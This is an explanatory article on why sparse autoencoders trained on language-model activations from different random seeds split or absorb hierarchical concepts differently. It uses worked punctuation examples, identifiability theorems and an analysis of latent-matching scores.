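# Why sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds resolve hierarchical concepts at different levels of detail

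## Concept hierarchies, sparse autoencoders and random seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into understandable parts. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal components. Single neurons are poor components for this purpose because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction across many neurons and only a few concepts are present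 at a time. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

Training starts from random numbers, and two SAEs that differ only in those numbers can divide the same network activity into different parts. Sometimes the difference may be in the level of detail. For example, one SAE might have a unit that responds to punctuation marks in general, while another has separate units for commas and full stops but no general punctuation unit.

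### How an SAE rewrites an activation

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The SAE first encodes this vector:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Training sets the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the biases $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero and, in some designs, many small positive values as well. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ belongs to one latent, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The SAE then decodes:

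$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a fixed bias plus the directions of the latents that fire, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fires. A latent's encoder weights determine when it fires and its decoder direction determines what it adds, and the two need not correspond to the same concept. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Widths vary greatly. For one layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents.

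Training lowers a loss with two terms, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write as

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. In an L1 SAE, the penalty is the sum of all activations. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Some sparsity restriction is necessary because a dictionary usually has more directions than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries. Many combinations of latents could therefore add up to the same vector, and the restriction favours those that use few latents.

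A sparse autoencoder's loss depends on the accuracy of the reconstruction and the sparsity of the code, so whether a latent tracks commas or all punctuation affects the loss only through those two terms.

### What the seed changes

A random number generator sets an SAE's initial weights, and the seed is the number that determines the generator's output. A run is one training of an SAE from one seed. To isolate the seed's effect, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, so every SAE saw the same text in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same with three seeds, so they could attribute any difference between the dictionaries to the initial weights.

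A new seed changes only where training starts. This can matter because the loss is not convex. It has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves, and training from a different start may settle in a different one. Paulo and Belrose give this as the mathematical reason for the disagreement they observed. Only 30% of features were shared between seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

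### Parents and children, splitting and absorption

Many concepts are special cases of others. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one concept the parent and another its child if the parent is present whenever the child is. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses the same relation using sets, with the child's set contained in the parent's.

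*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to explain how SAEs mishandle hierarchies. The parent concept is "punctuation mark", and its children are "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", which are siblings of one another. Every comma is a punctuation mark, but the reverse is not true.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that the language model has a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for "punctuation mark" and directions $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ for what is specific to commas, full stops and question marks. The activation contains $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ at a comma, $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{s}$ at a full stop, and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q}$ at a question mark. An SAE with one latent for each of the four directions would mirror the hierarchy exactly, but trained SAEs often do not learn this set of latents.

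In feature splitting, one dictionary has several specific latents where another has one general latent. (The literature uses "feature" for both the concept and the latent, and the names of both phenomena keep this ambiguity.) The comma latent has the decoder direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, the full-stop latent has $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{s}$, and the question-mark latent has $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q}$. Reconstruction is no worse, but no latent represents punctuation in general, and the direction $\mathbf{p}$ appears only as a component of the others. *Tree SAE* (2026) therefore describes such latents with labels like "punctuation mark and comma". How much harm this does depends on the purpose. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and with a capital "L". They did not regard this as a defect, since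 both latents are easy to identify and the pair is more useful than a single latent for some purposes.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains but fails to fire on some of its cases, because a more specific latent includes the general direction and fires there instead. In the punctuation family, the comma latent again has the direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. The punctuation latent keeps the direction $\mathbf{p}$ and fires on full stops and question marks, but not on commas. This lowers the loss because a comma now needs one active latent instead of two.

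Chanin and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, describe a real example from another Gemma 2 SAE. One latent fires on most tokens that start with "S", and anyone who looked at its typical examples would label it that way. It does not fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions), this component is only about a fifth as large as in the general latent, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute roughly the same amount. To check that the component mattered to the model, they switched off the "short" latent, which had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the "starts with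 S" component from the latent's direction. The SAE therefore still represented the first letter of "short", but in a latent labelled for the word.

### Four ways to represent one family

A run can therefore represent the punctuation family in at least four ways. The table shows what each of them does with a comma.

| Representation | Latents and their decoder directions | Fires on a comma | Reconstruction of a comma |
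|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | punctuation ($\mathbf{p}$) | punctuation | $\mathbf{p}$; the part $\mathbf{c}$ is missing |
| Children only | comma ($\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$), full stop ($\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}$), question mark ($\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$) | comma | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ |
| Parent and children together | punctuation ($\mathbf{p}$), comma ($\mathbf{c}$), full stop ($\mathbf{s}$), question mark ($\mathbf{q}$) | punctuation and comma | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ |
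| Parent with exceptions | punctuation ($\mathbf{p}$, silent on commas), comma ($\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$) | comma | $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ |

The table ignores the lengths of the decoder directions. SAE training commonly fixes these at one, and the strength of each latent's firing makes up the difference. The parent-only row is also simplified, since an SAE with a single punctuation latent could lower its error by tilting that latent's direction from $\mathbf{p}$ towards the average punctuation mark in the training text.

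Real dictionaries can mix these patterns. A run may absorb "comma" into a latent with the direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ but keep a full-stop latent with the plain direction $\mathbf{s}$, which fires alongside the general punctuation latent. There is also no sharp boundary between the patterns. If every child becomes an exception, the punctuation latent has nothing left to fire on, and the run has only child latents. A punctuation latent that still fired on semicolons and dashes, but on nothing more common, would be close to that point.

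Granularity is the level of a concept family at which a dictionary has latents. It is seed-dependent when two runs that differ only in their seed fall in different rows of the table, for instance when one has only the parent and the other has only the children. It is also seed-dependent when both runs fall in the same row but differ in the details. Both may have a parent with exceptions, but the general latent doesn't fire on commas in one run and doesn't fire on question marks in the other. Or both may have latents for some of the children, but not the same ones.

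In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI argues that SAEs can end up with different representations when several different absorptions lead to similar losses. The group also reports latents that fire often in one run but have no counterpart in another, which it takes as evidence that different seeds absorb different tokens or concepts. It presents this as a belief and says it was still looking for better ways to measure the effect. Paulo and Belrose, who work at EleutherAI, later doubted that absorption is the main source of seed dependence. Most other studies measure either agreement between seeds or absorption within a single run, so claims about granularity across seeds usually have to be inferred from the two together.

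If the level of detail depends on the seed, a researcher who finds a "punctuation mark" latent in one training run may find no such latent in the next. Switching off one latent may suppress punctuation in one run but miss commas in another. The number of exceptions to a general latent may also depend more on the run than on the language model.

### Reordering, width and noise

Two runs can look different for reasons unrelated to granularity, the most trivial being the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix, and the columns of its decoder matrix to match, makes the weights look quite different without changing the function the SAE computes. The comma latent may be number 12 in one run and number 9,000 in another. Song and colleagues therefore count two dictionaries as equivalent if their directions agree after reordering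 and rescaling. Any comparison of seeds has to pair up the latents first, and only a difference that remains under the best pairing can be a difference in granularity.

Width is easier to confuse with the seed, because most of what researchers know about splitting comes from comparing SAEs of different sizes. For example, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words in general, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent doesn't fire on "Lily", which has its own latent. This is an example of absorption. The two SAEs differ in granularity, but they also differ in width, so we can't infer from this comparison that two SAEs with 1,000 latents each would differ if they were trained from different seeds.

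*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures the effects of seed and width separately. It compares SAEs of equal width trained from different seeds, and it also counts how many of a dictionary's directions persist, meaning they have a match in all the larger dictionaries. At a width of 512, 91.8% of directions had a match in the other seed's SAE. At 32,768, where the SAE also used twice as many active latents, 54.5% did. The share of directions that persisted hardly depended on the seed. It was 59.2% for one seed and 57.2% for the other at the smaller width, and 48.5% and 48.8% at the larger. Two SAEs can therefore differ in nearly half of their directions and still have almost the same share that persist.

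Noise from latents that almost never fire does not account for most of the disagreement between runs, at least in the sparser SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained. Such latents should not be expected to reappear in another run, but there were few of them. Lim and colleagues treated a latent's statistics as reliable only if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million tokens of text. With 64 active latents per token, 97.3% of latents in one run met this threshold, but only 64.2% had a close match in both of the other runs. About a third of the latents therefore fired often enough to meet the threshold but had no close match in at least one other run.

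A latent can also fire regularly without tracking anything in particular. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in the other run have good explanations. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match under the pairing was a latent for single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. But a good explanation doesn't prove that a latent tracks a real concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that automatic methods can give latents plausible explanations even in random settings. They argue that latents that almost never recur across seeds contribute little to reconstruction individually, but together span a region of activation space that does recur. Different runs seem to divide that region differently.

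Gerasimov and colleagues also report that explanations of these unstable latents mention substrings, capital letters and punctuation more often than explanations of stable ones do, so the punctuation family is less artificial than it may look. But they do not test whether the latents are related as parent and child. Their result rules out pure noise, but runs could divide a shared region differently even if it contained no hierarchy, so granularity is one of several possible explanations.

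## Why a hierarchy allows more than one good dictionary

Two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries because several dictionaries have the same loss, or because training stops at one that does not have the lowest possible loss. A concept hierarchy can contribute in both ways.

### When the data do not determine the dictionary

Suppose the activations contain only two patterns: $\mathbf{p}$, for a generic punctuation mark, and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, for a comma. The dictionaries $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$ and $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}\}$ both reconstruct the two patterns exactly, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction error.

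This may seem to conflict with a known theorem. SAEs are a recent form of sparse dictionary learning, and mathematicians in that older field have proved that data can determine their dictionary under certain conditions. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, to argue that TopK SAEs can learn the same dictionary from every seed. Call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries differ from zero. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the spark condition if two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

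$$A\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{f}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{f} = \mathbf{f}' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{f}'$$

The spark condition is equivalent to requiring that any $2k$ of the dictionary's directions be linearly independent. By the theorem, there is a "witness set" of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ $k$-sparse codes for dictionaries with $d$ latents. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both use $k$-sparse codes to reproduce the activations built from this set, they are the same except for the order and scaling of their directions.

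Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. The TopK step guarantees $k$-sparse codes, and training lowers the reconstruction error towards zero. The spark condition follows if the SAE has what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. If two $k$-sparse codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder would have to return both from a single input, so they must be the same code.

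The remaining condition is that the data must contain the witness set. This set has $k\binom{d}{k}$ codes for each of the $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ latents, so every combination of $k$ latents has to occur. A hierarchy rules some combinations out. For example, suppose we add two unrelated concepts with directions $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and at most two of the four concepts can be present at a time. If a comma is always a punctuation mark, two of the six possible pairs, $\{\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{u}\}$ and $\{\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{w}\}$, never occur.

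Only those two pairs could have distinguished the dictionaries. The dictionary $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{w}\}$ would represent the activation $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u}$ with two latents. The dictionary $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{w}\}$ would need three, because it can only obtain $\mathbf{c}$ by subtracting $\mathbf{p}$ from $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. An SAE could not do this subtraction, because its latents never take negative values. But the data contain neither pair, so both dictionaries fit all the data with at most two latents per activation. Both also satisfy the spark condition.

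Later theorems need fewer combinations but have the same problem. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves uniqueness from a restricted collection of combinations, provided that, for each latent, the combinations containing it have no other latent in common. A child fails this condition by definition, because every combination that contains "comma" also contains "punctuation mark". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a broader kind of uniqueness, in which any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents on one input. It again assumes that the data include every combination. The paper gives the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word as long as the two appear together. When a tree appears alone,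 the speaker needs another word meaning "no sidewalk". A child concept never appears without its parent, so a latent that combines the two never needs such a correction.

Even without hierarchies, it is unclear how far these theorems apply to trained SAEs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that computing a dictionary's spark is NP-hard, so researchers cannot in practice check the condition for a large dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that little is known about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual SAE encoder, which is close to linear, is too simple to find the codes the theorems describe.

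### Why sparsity favours absorption

Sparsity breaks the tie between $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$ and $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}\}$. Chanin and colleagues prove this for an L1 SAE by defining a family of SAEs that runs continuously from no absorption to full absorption. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree. In the notation of the punctuation example, with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ orthogonal and of length one, the two latents are:

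- a general latent with encoder weights $\mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{p}$
- a comma latent with encoder weights $\mathbf{c}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$

When $\mathbf{p}$ occurs alone, only the general latent fires, with strength 1. At a comma, the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the comma latent with strength 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

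$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

So $\delta$ affects only the sparsity penalty. If the parent occurs alone with probability $a$ and with its child with probability $b$, the average sum of activations is $a + b(2-\delta)$. This sum falls linearly as $\delta$ rises, provided $b > 0$.

The proof leaves out one detail of real training. The decoder direction $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is more than one, and an SAE could always shrink its L1 penalty by lengthening its directions and weakening its activations. Training therefore either fixes the lengths at one or, as in the L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues, multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the two remedies have the same optimal solutions up to scaling.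 With either, the cost becomes

$$a + b\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right]$$

which also falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, though more slowly. The table works through an illustration in which the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%.

| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | General latent's strength at a comma | L1 cost in the original proof | L1 cost with directions of length one | Average number of active latents |
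|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.4 |

The correction reduces the saving from 20% to about 12% but does not eliminate it. Unlike the L1 costs, the number of active latents in the last column stays at 0.5 until the general latent is completely silent on commas, then drops to 0.4. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty, but a TopK SAE, which limits only the number of active latents, gains nothing until absorption is complete and frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in the TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B, as well as in L1 SAEs.

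Every SAE in this family also has the round-trip property. If the general latent has strength $g$ and the comma latent has strength $h$, the decoder produces $(g + \delta h)\mathbf{p} + h\mathbf{c}$, and the encoder recovers exactly $g$ and $h$ from it. The spark condition holds at every degree of absorption, so it can't exclude absorption.

The proof shows only that the loss falls along one chosen path, which training may not follow. It also assumes that each concept always has the same strength. If the activation at one comma were $1.2\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, a comma latent with the direction $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ would leave $0.2\,\mathbf{p}$ unexplained, and the general latent could fire weakly to supply it. Chanin and colleagues saw this in a toy SAE and call it partial absorption.

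Dorrell reaches a similar result without choosing a path. He studies an idealised L1 problem in which the encoder can produce any non-negative code, and derives a condition that the latents must meet at any local optimum. For two latents whose decoder directions are separated by an angle $\theta$, the range of one latent's activations on inputs where the other is off must contain $-\cos\theta$. These activations are measured from the latent's average over all inputs and scaled so that its lowest possible value is $-1$.

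In the same illustration, the condition rules out a separate parent and child. The comma latent is off whenever the punctuation latent is off, so the range shrinks to the single point $-1$. The directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are orthogonal, so $-\cos\theta$ is 0, which lies outside the range, and some small change must therefore lower the loss. The absorbed pair $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ meets the condition because its $-\cos\theta$ of about $-0.71$ lies within both ranges, which run from $-1$ to 9 when the general latent is off and from $-1$ to 2.3 when the comma latent is off. More generally, Dorrell concludes that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only while another is active, which rules out a separate child latent.

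Complete splitting, in which every child latent has absorbed the parent direction, is the end of the same scale. With directions of length one, each comma, full stop or question mark then adds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to the L1 penalty, compared with 2 when a parent and child latent fire together. The three marks also need only three latents instead of four, which leaves the fourth free to represent something else.

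Researchers who want separate levels have to build them into the dictionary. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) constructs its dictionary by hand from a top-level concept such as "animal" and the differences between each concept and its parent, such as "cat" minus "mammal". Otherwise, according to the paper, the sparsest explanation of a picture of a cat would be "cat" alone.

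The geometry of a model's activations can prevent absorption, however. A latent in an SAE with a plain ReLU activation fires on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that one such latent can separate a set of inputs from the rest only if the smallest convex regions around the two groups do not overlap. If commas lay between full stops and question marks in activation space, for example, no single latent could fire on full stops and question marks but not on commas. This limit depends on the model's activations, so it is the same for every seed.

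### How equally good dictionaries can differ

The pressure towards absorption is the same in every run, so on its own it would lead all runs to absorb the same children. Something else must allow different runs to absorb different children, and a shortage of latents is one candidate.

Take three equally common children with activations $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$, where all four directions are orthogonal and of length one. Let the SAE have two latents, no bias, and room for one active latent at a time. This and the calculations that follow are illustrations, not results from the literature. Two children have to share a latent. If they are the full stop and the question mark, the best shared direction points at their midpoint, $\mathbf{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{q})$. Each of the two marks then lies $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{q})$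 away from its reconstruction in one direction or the other, a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The comma has its own latent and no error, so the mean squared error is

$$\frac{0 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A single latent for all three marks would do worse, with an error of $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Latents for two of the children, with no adjustment for the third, would also do worse, with an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

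Nothing in the data favours the comma, so three dictionaries are equally good, each giving a different child its own latent. The shared latent points mostly along $\mathbf{p}$, so a researcher could easily label it "punctuation mark" and find that it does not fire on commas in one run, on full stops in another and on question marks in a third. The three runs would look like three cases of absorption with different exceptions.

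The number of tied dictionaries grows quickly with the number of children. In the same set-up, $n$ children that share a latent add $n-1$ to the total squared error, so the total depends only on the number of groups, not on which children are in them. With four children and two latents, there are seven tied dictionaries. Four of them give one child its own latent and group the other three, and the remaining three divide the children into pairs. With ten children and four latents, there are 34,105 tied dictionaries.

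Ties can also change which level a dictionary represents. Suppose an SAE has three latents for four equally common concepts in two families, commas and full stops in one and "red" and "blue" in the other. The loss is lowest when the two children in one family share a single latent for their parent, which gives a mean squared error of $\tfrac{1}{4}$. Merging either family gives the same loss, so one run may have separate latents for commas and full stops but a single latent for colour words, while another has a single latent for punctuation and separate latents for the two colours.

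Exact ties depend on equal frequencies, which real text does not have. Suppose commas make up half of the marks in the three-child example, full stops 30% and question marks 20%. The single best dictionary then gives commas their own latent and has an error of 0.235. Giving full stops their own latent instead raises the error only slightly, to 0.264, while giving question marks theirs raises it to 0.364. All three dictionaries are local optima when the encoder always picks the better of the two latents, so a run that starts near the second-best one can stay there.

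*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves more generally that hierarchies give rise to activation patterns with absorption that are partial minima, points at which changing one part of the weights while holding the rest fixed brings no improvement. In the paper's example of four dog breeds, one latent fires only on border collies and another fires on the other three breeds, which is the same form as four of the seven tied dictionaries above. Nothing in the hierarchy singles out border collies, so another run could presumably settle on a different breed, although the theorem does not concern seeds.

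Very large dictionaries would remove the local optima, but not in a useful way. Dorrell shows that the idealised L1 problem becomes convex, so that every local optimum is a global one, once the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points. A million tokens would require about 500 billion latents. At that size, the optimal dictionary gives a separate latent to each direction in which data occur, so it has no general latents.

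Training that stops early can add to the disagreement. Song and colleagues tracked the average similarity between matched latents from different runs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. For BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, the similarity was still rising after 250,000 training steps. Some of the differences between these runs might therefore disappear with longer training, whereas differences caused by exact ties would remain. Experiments with known concepts show that too many latents can also allow more than one solution, because several latents may then fit one concept equally well.

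### When theory predicts a particular level

When there is no tie, the properties of the data and the sparsity setting may determine the level of detail. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive a boundary between two levels. They use "absorption" to mean that the children merge into one shared family direction, which amounts to a dictionary with only the parent. This differs from the meaning used so far, which comes from Chanin and colleagues, where a specific latent takes over the parent's direction.

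In their model, a family has a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ and $K$ children with directions $\mathbf{v} + \alpha\mathbf{r}_i$. The vectors $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{r}_i$ are orthogonal and of length one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Each child is present independently of the others, so several can occur on one input. The penalty charges an amount $\lambda$ for every active latent, whatever its strength. On an input with $k$ children present, a dictionary of children reconstructs the activation exactly and pays $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent pays for one latent and loses everything specific to the children, for a total of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent is at least as cheap when

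$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the boundary is 2 for two children, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. The general level becomes the better choice sooner when many children occur together, because one latent then replaces many.

With one child present there is no boundary, because both dictionaries use one latent and only the children's dictionary reconstructs the input exactly. In the punctuation example, a token is normally a comma or a full stop but not both, so in this model no sparsity penalty, however high, would favour a general latent over the specific ones. The children in the three-child example merged because there were too few latents, not because of the sparsity penalty.

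Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data, using 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 samples for each. The penalty at which the parent gave the lower loss on half of the samples with at least two children was within 15% of the prediction for every combination. They computed the two dictionaries' losses directly and trained no SAE, so this test mainly confirms the algebra and the step from single inputs to averages. They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, and the crossover came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of them. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent together with latents for what was specific to some children. The predicted boundary doesn't account for this mixture because it compares only the two pure dictionaries.

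Evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues took word families from WordNet, a lexical database, and compared how closely the decoder directions of public SAEs for Pythia-160M matched each family's parent and its children. The parent's advantage should be smaller in families with a higher estimated boundary. On families held back for a final test, the correlations were in the predicted direction, at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. However, the researchers developed this measure after a preregistered test had failed. That test, based on which latent fired most strongly, gave a correlation of +0.41, where they had predicted −0.6 or lower.

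The formula for the boundary does not include the seed. Far from the boundary, one of the two dictionaries has a clearly lower loss, so training favors the same level of detail in every run. Runs with different seeds could plausibly learn different levels near the boundary, where the losses are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes a more optimistic prediction about width. Its central theorem is that a dictionary close enough to the best one recovers the most prevalent of the model's true features, and recovers more of them as it grows. The basic version assumes that each of any two features sometimes occurs without the other, but a child never occurs without its parent. A further theorem extends the result to hierarchies, with an adjustment. It implies that a sufficiently wide SAE has latents for both levels, so a parent that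 disappears as an SAE grows should return when it grows further. The paper tests this on two text-embedding models, with hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths, about 65,000 and 131,000 latents, and in some cases the parent faded at intermediate widths and then returned.

This appears to contradict the finding of Chanin and colleagues that absorption was more common in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. However, the models and measures differ, and the theories assume different objectives. The proof about absorption depends on an objective that directly favors using fewer latents, whereas the recovery theorem limits how many latents may fire on an input and then counts only reconstruction error.

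The recovery theorem also implies that two runs with different seeds must share the most prevalent features, including parents, if both come close to the best dictionary. It does not establish whether they share the rarer features. In the paper's comparison of seeds, wider dictionaries were less similar to each other overall, even though they should contain more of the hierarchy according to the theory.

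## What matching scores show when runs differ in granularity

Most evidence on agreement between seeds comes from pairing up the latents of two runs and summarising the comparison in a number, such as the average similarity of the pairs. These numbers measure how similar the latents are, but not whether one run represents a concept family at a more general level than the other.

### How researchers match latents

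Paulo and Belrose match the latents of two runs one-to-one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They do this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder weights. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7. Any other latent is an orphan. The threshold suits their data because the cosines form two clusters, one high and one low. When a latent had different partners in the two pairings, both cosines were usually low.

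A one-to-one pairing has to give every latent a partner, even if nothing suitable is left. In one example, the algorithm paired a latent for abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations with the other run's latent for punctuation marks, at a similarity of 0.44. The first run might still have had latents for punctuation, such as separate ones for commas and full stops, that were paired with other latents.

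A simpler method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, the latent in the other run with the highest cosine similarity, so several latents can have the same neighbour. If one run has only a general punctuation latent and another has separate latents for commas and full stops, the general latent can be the nearest neighbour of both, but a one-to-one pairing can match it to only one of them. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same similarity under either method, and that the proportion of shared latents hardly changed.

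Song and colleagues use an average instead of a threshold. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $d$ latents each, the pairwise mean correlation coefficient is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|\langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is a decoder direction and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The score is 1 if the dictionaries differ only in the order and scaling of their directions. It leaves out the encoders, and an average can hide very different situations. A score of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated.

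### When one concept counts as two

Illustrative calculations with the punctuation example show how these scores behave when granularity differs. The directions are again orthogonal and of length one, but the parent direction now has a strength $t$ relative to the child's, so the activation at a comma is $t\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$.

Suppose run A represents punctuation and commas separately, while run B has absorbed commas. The comma latent has the direction $\mathbf{c}$ in run A and $t\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ in run B. Both latents fire on commas and on nothing else, but the cosine of their decoder directions is

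$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

At $t = 1$, this is 0.707, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. It falls below the threshold once the parent direction is about 2% stronger than the child direction. The comma latent then counts as an orphan in both runs, as if each run had learned a concept that the other had not.

The general latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{p}$ in both runs, so its decoder cosine is 1, even though the latent fires on commas in run A and not in run B. Its encoder weights do differ. In the construction that Chanin and colleagues use in their proof, they change from $\mathbf{p}$ to $\mathbf{p} - t\mathbf{c}$, again giving a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, a single absorption can therefore turn two latents into orphans, the comma latent because of its decoder and the general latent because of its encoder.

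PW-MCC can't detect the change in the general latent. Suppose both runs have a general latent, a comma latent and a question-mark latent, but run A has absorbed only commas and run B only question marks. With $t = 1$, the general latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and the other two pairs each have a cosine of 0.707, for an average of 0.80. Song and colleagues regard a score of about 0.80 as high for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Their runs may not differ in this way, but the score alone doesn't rule it out.

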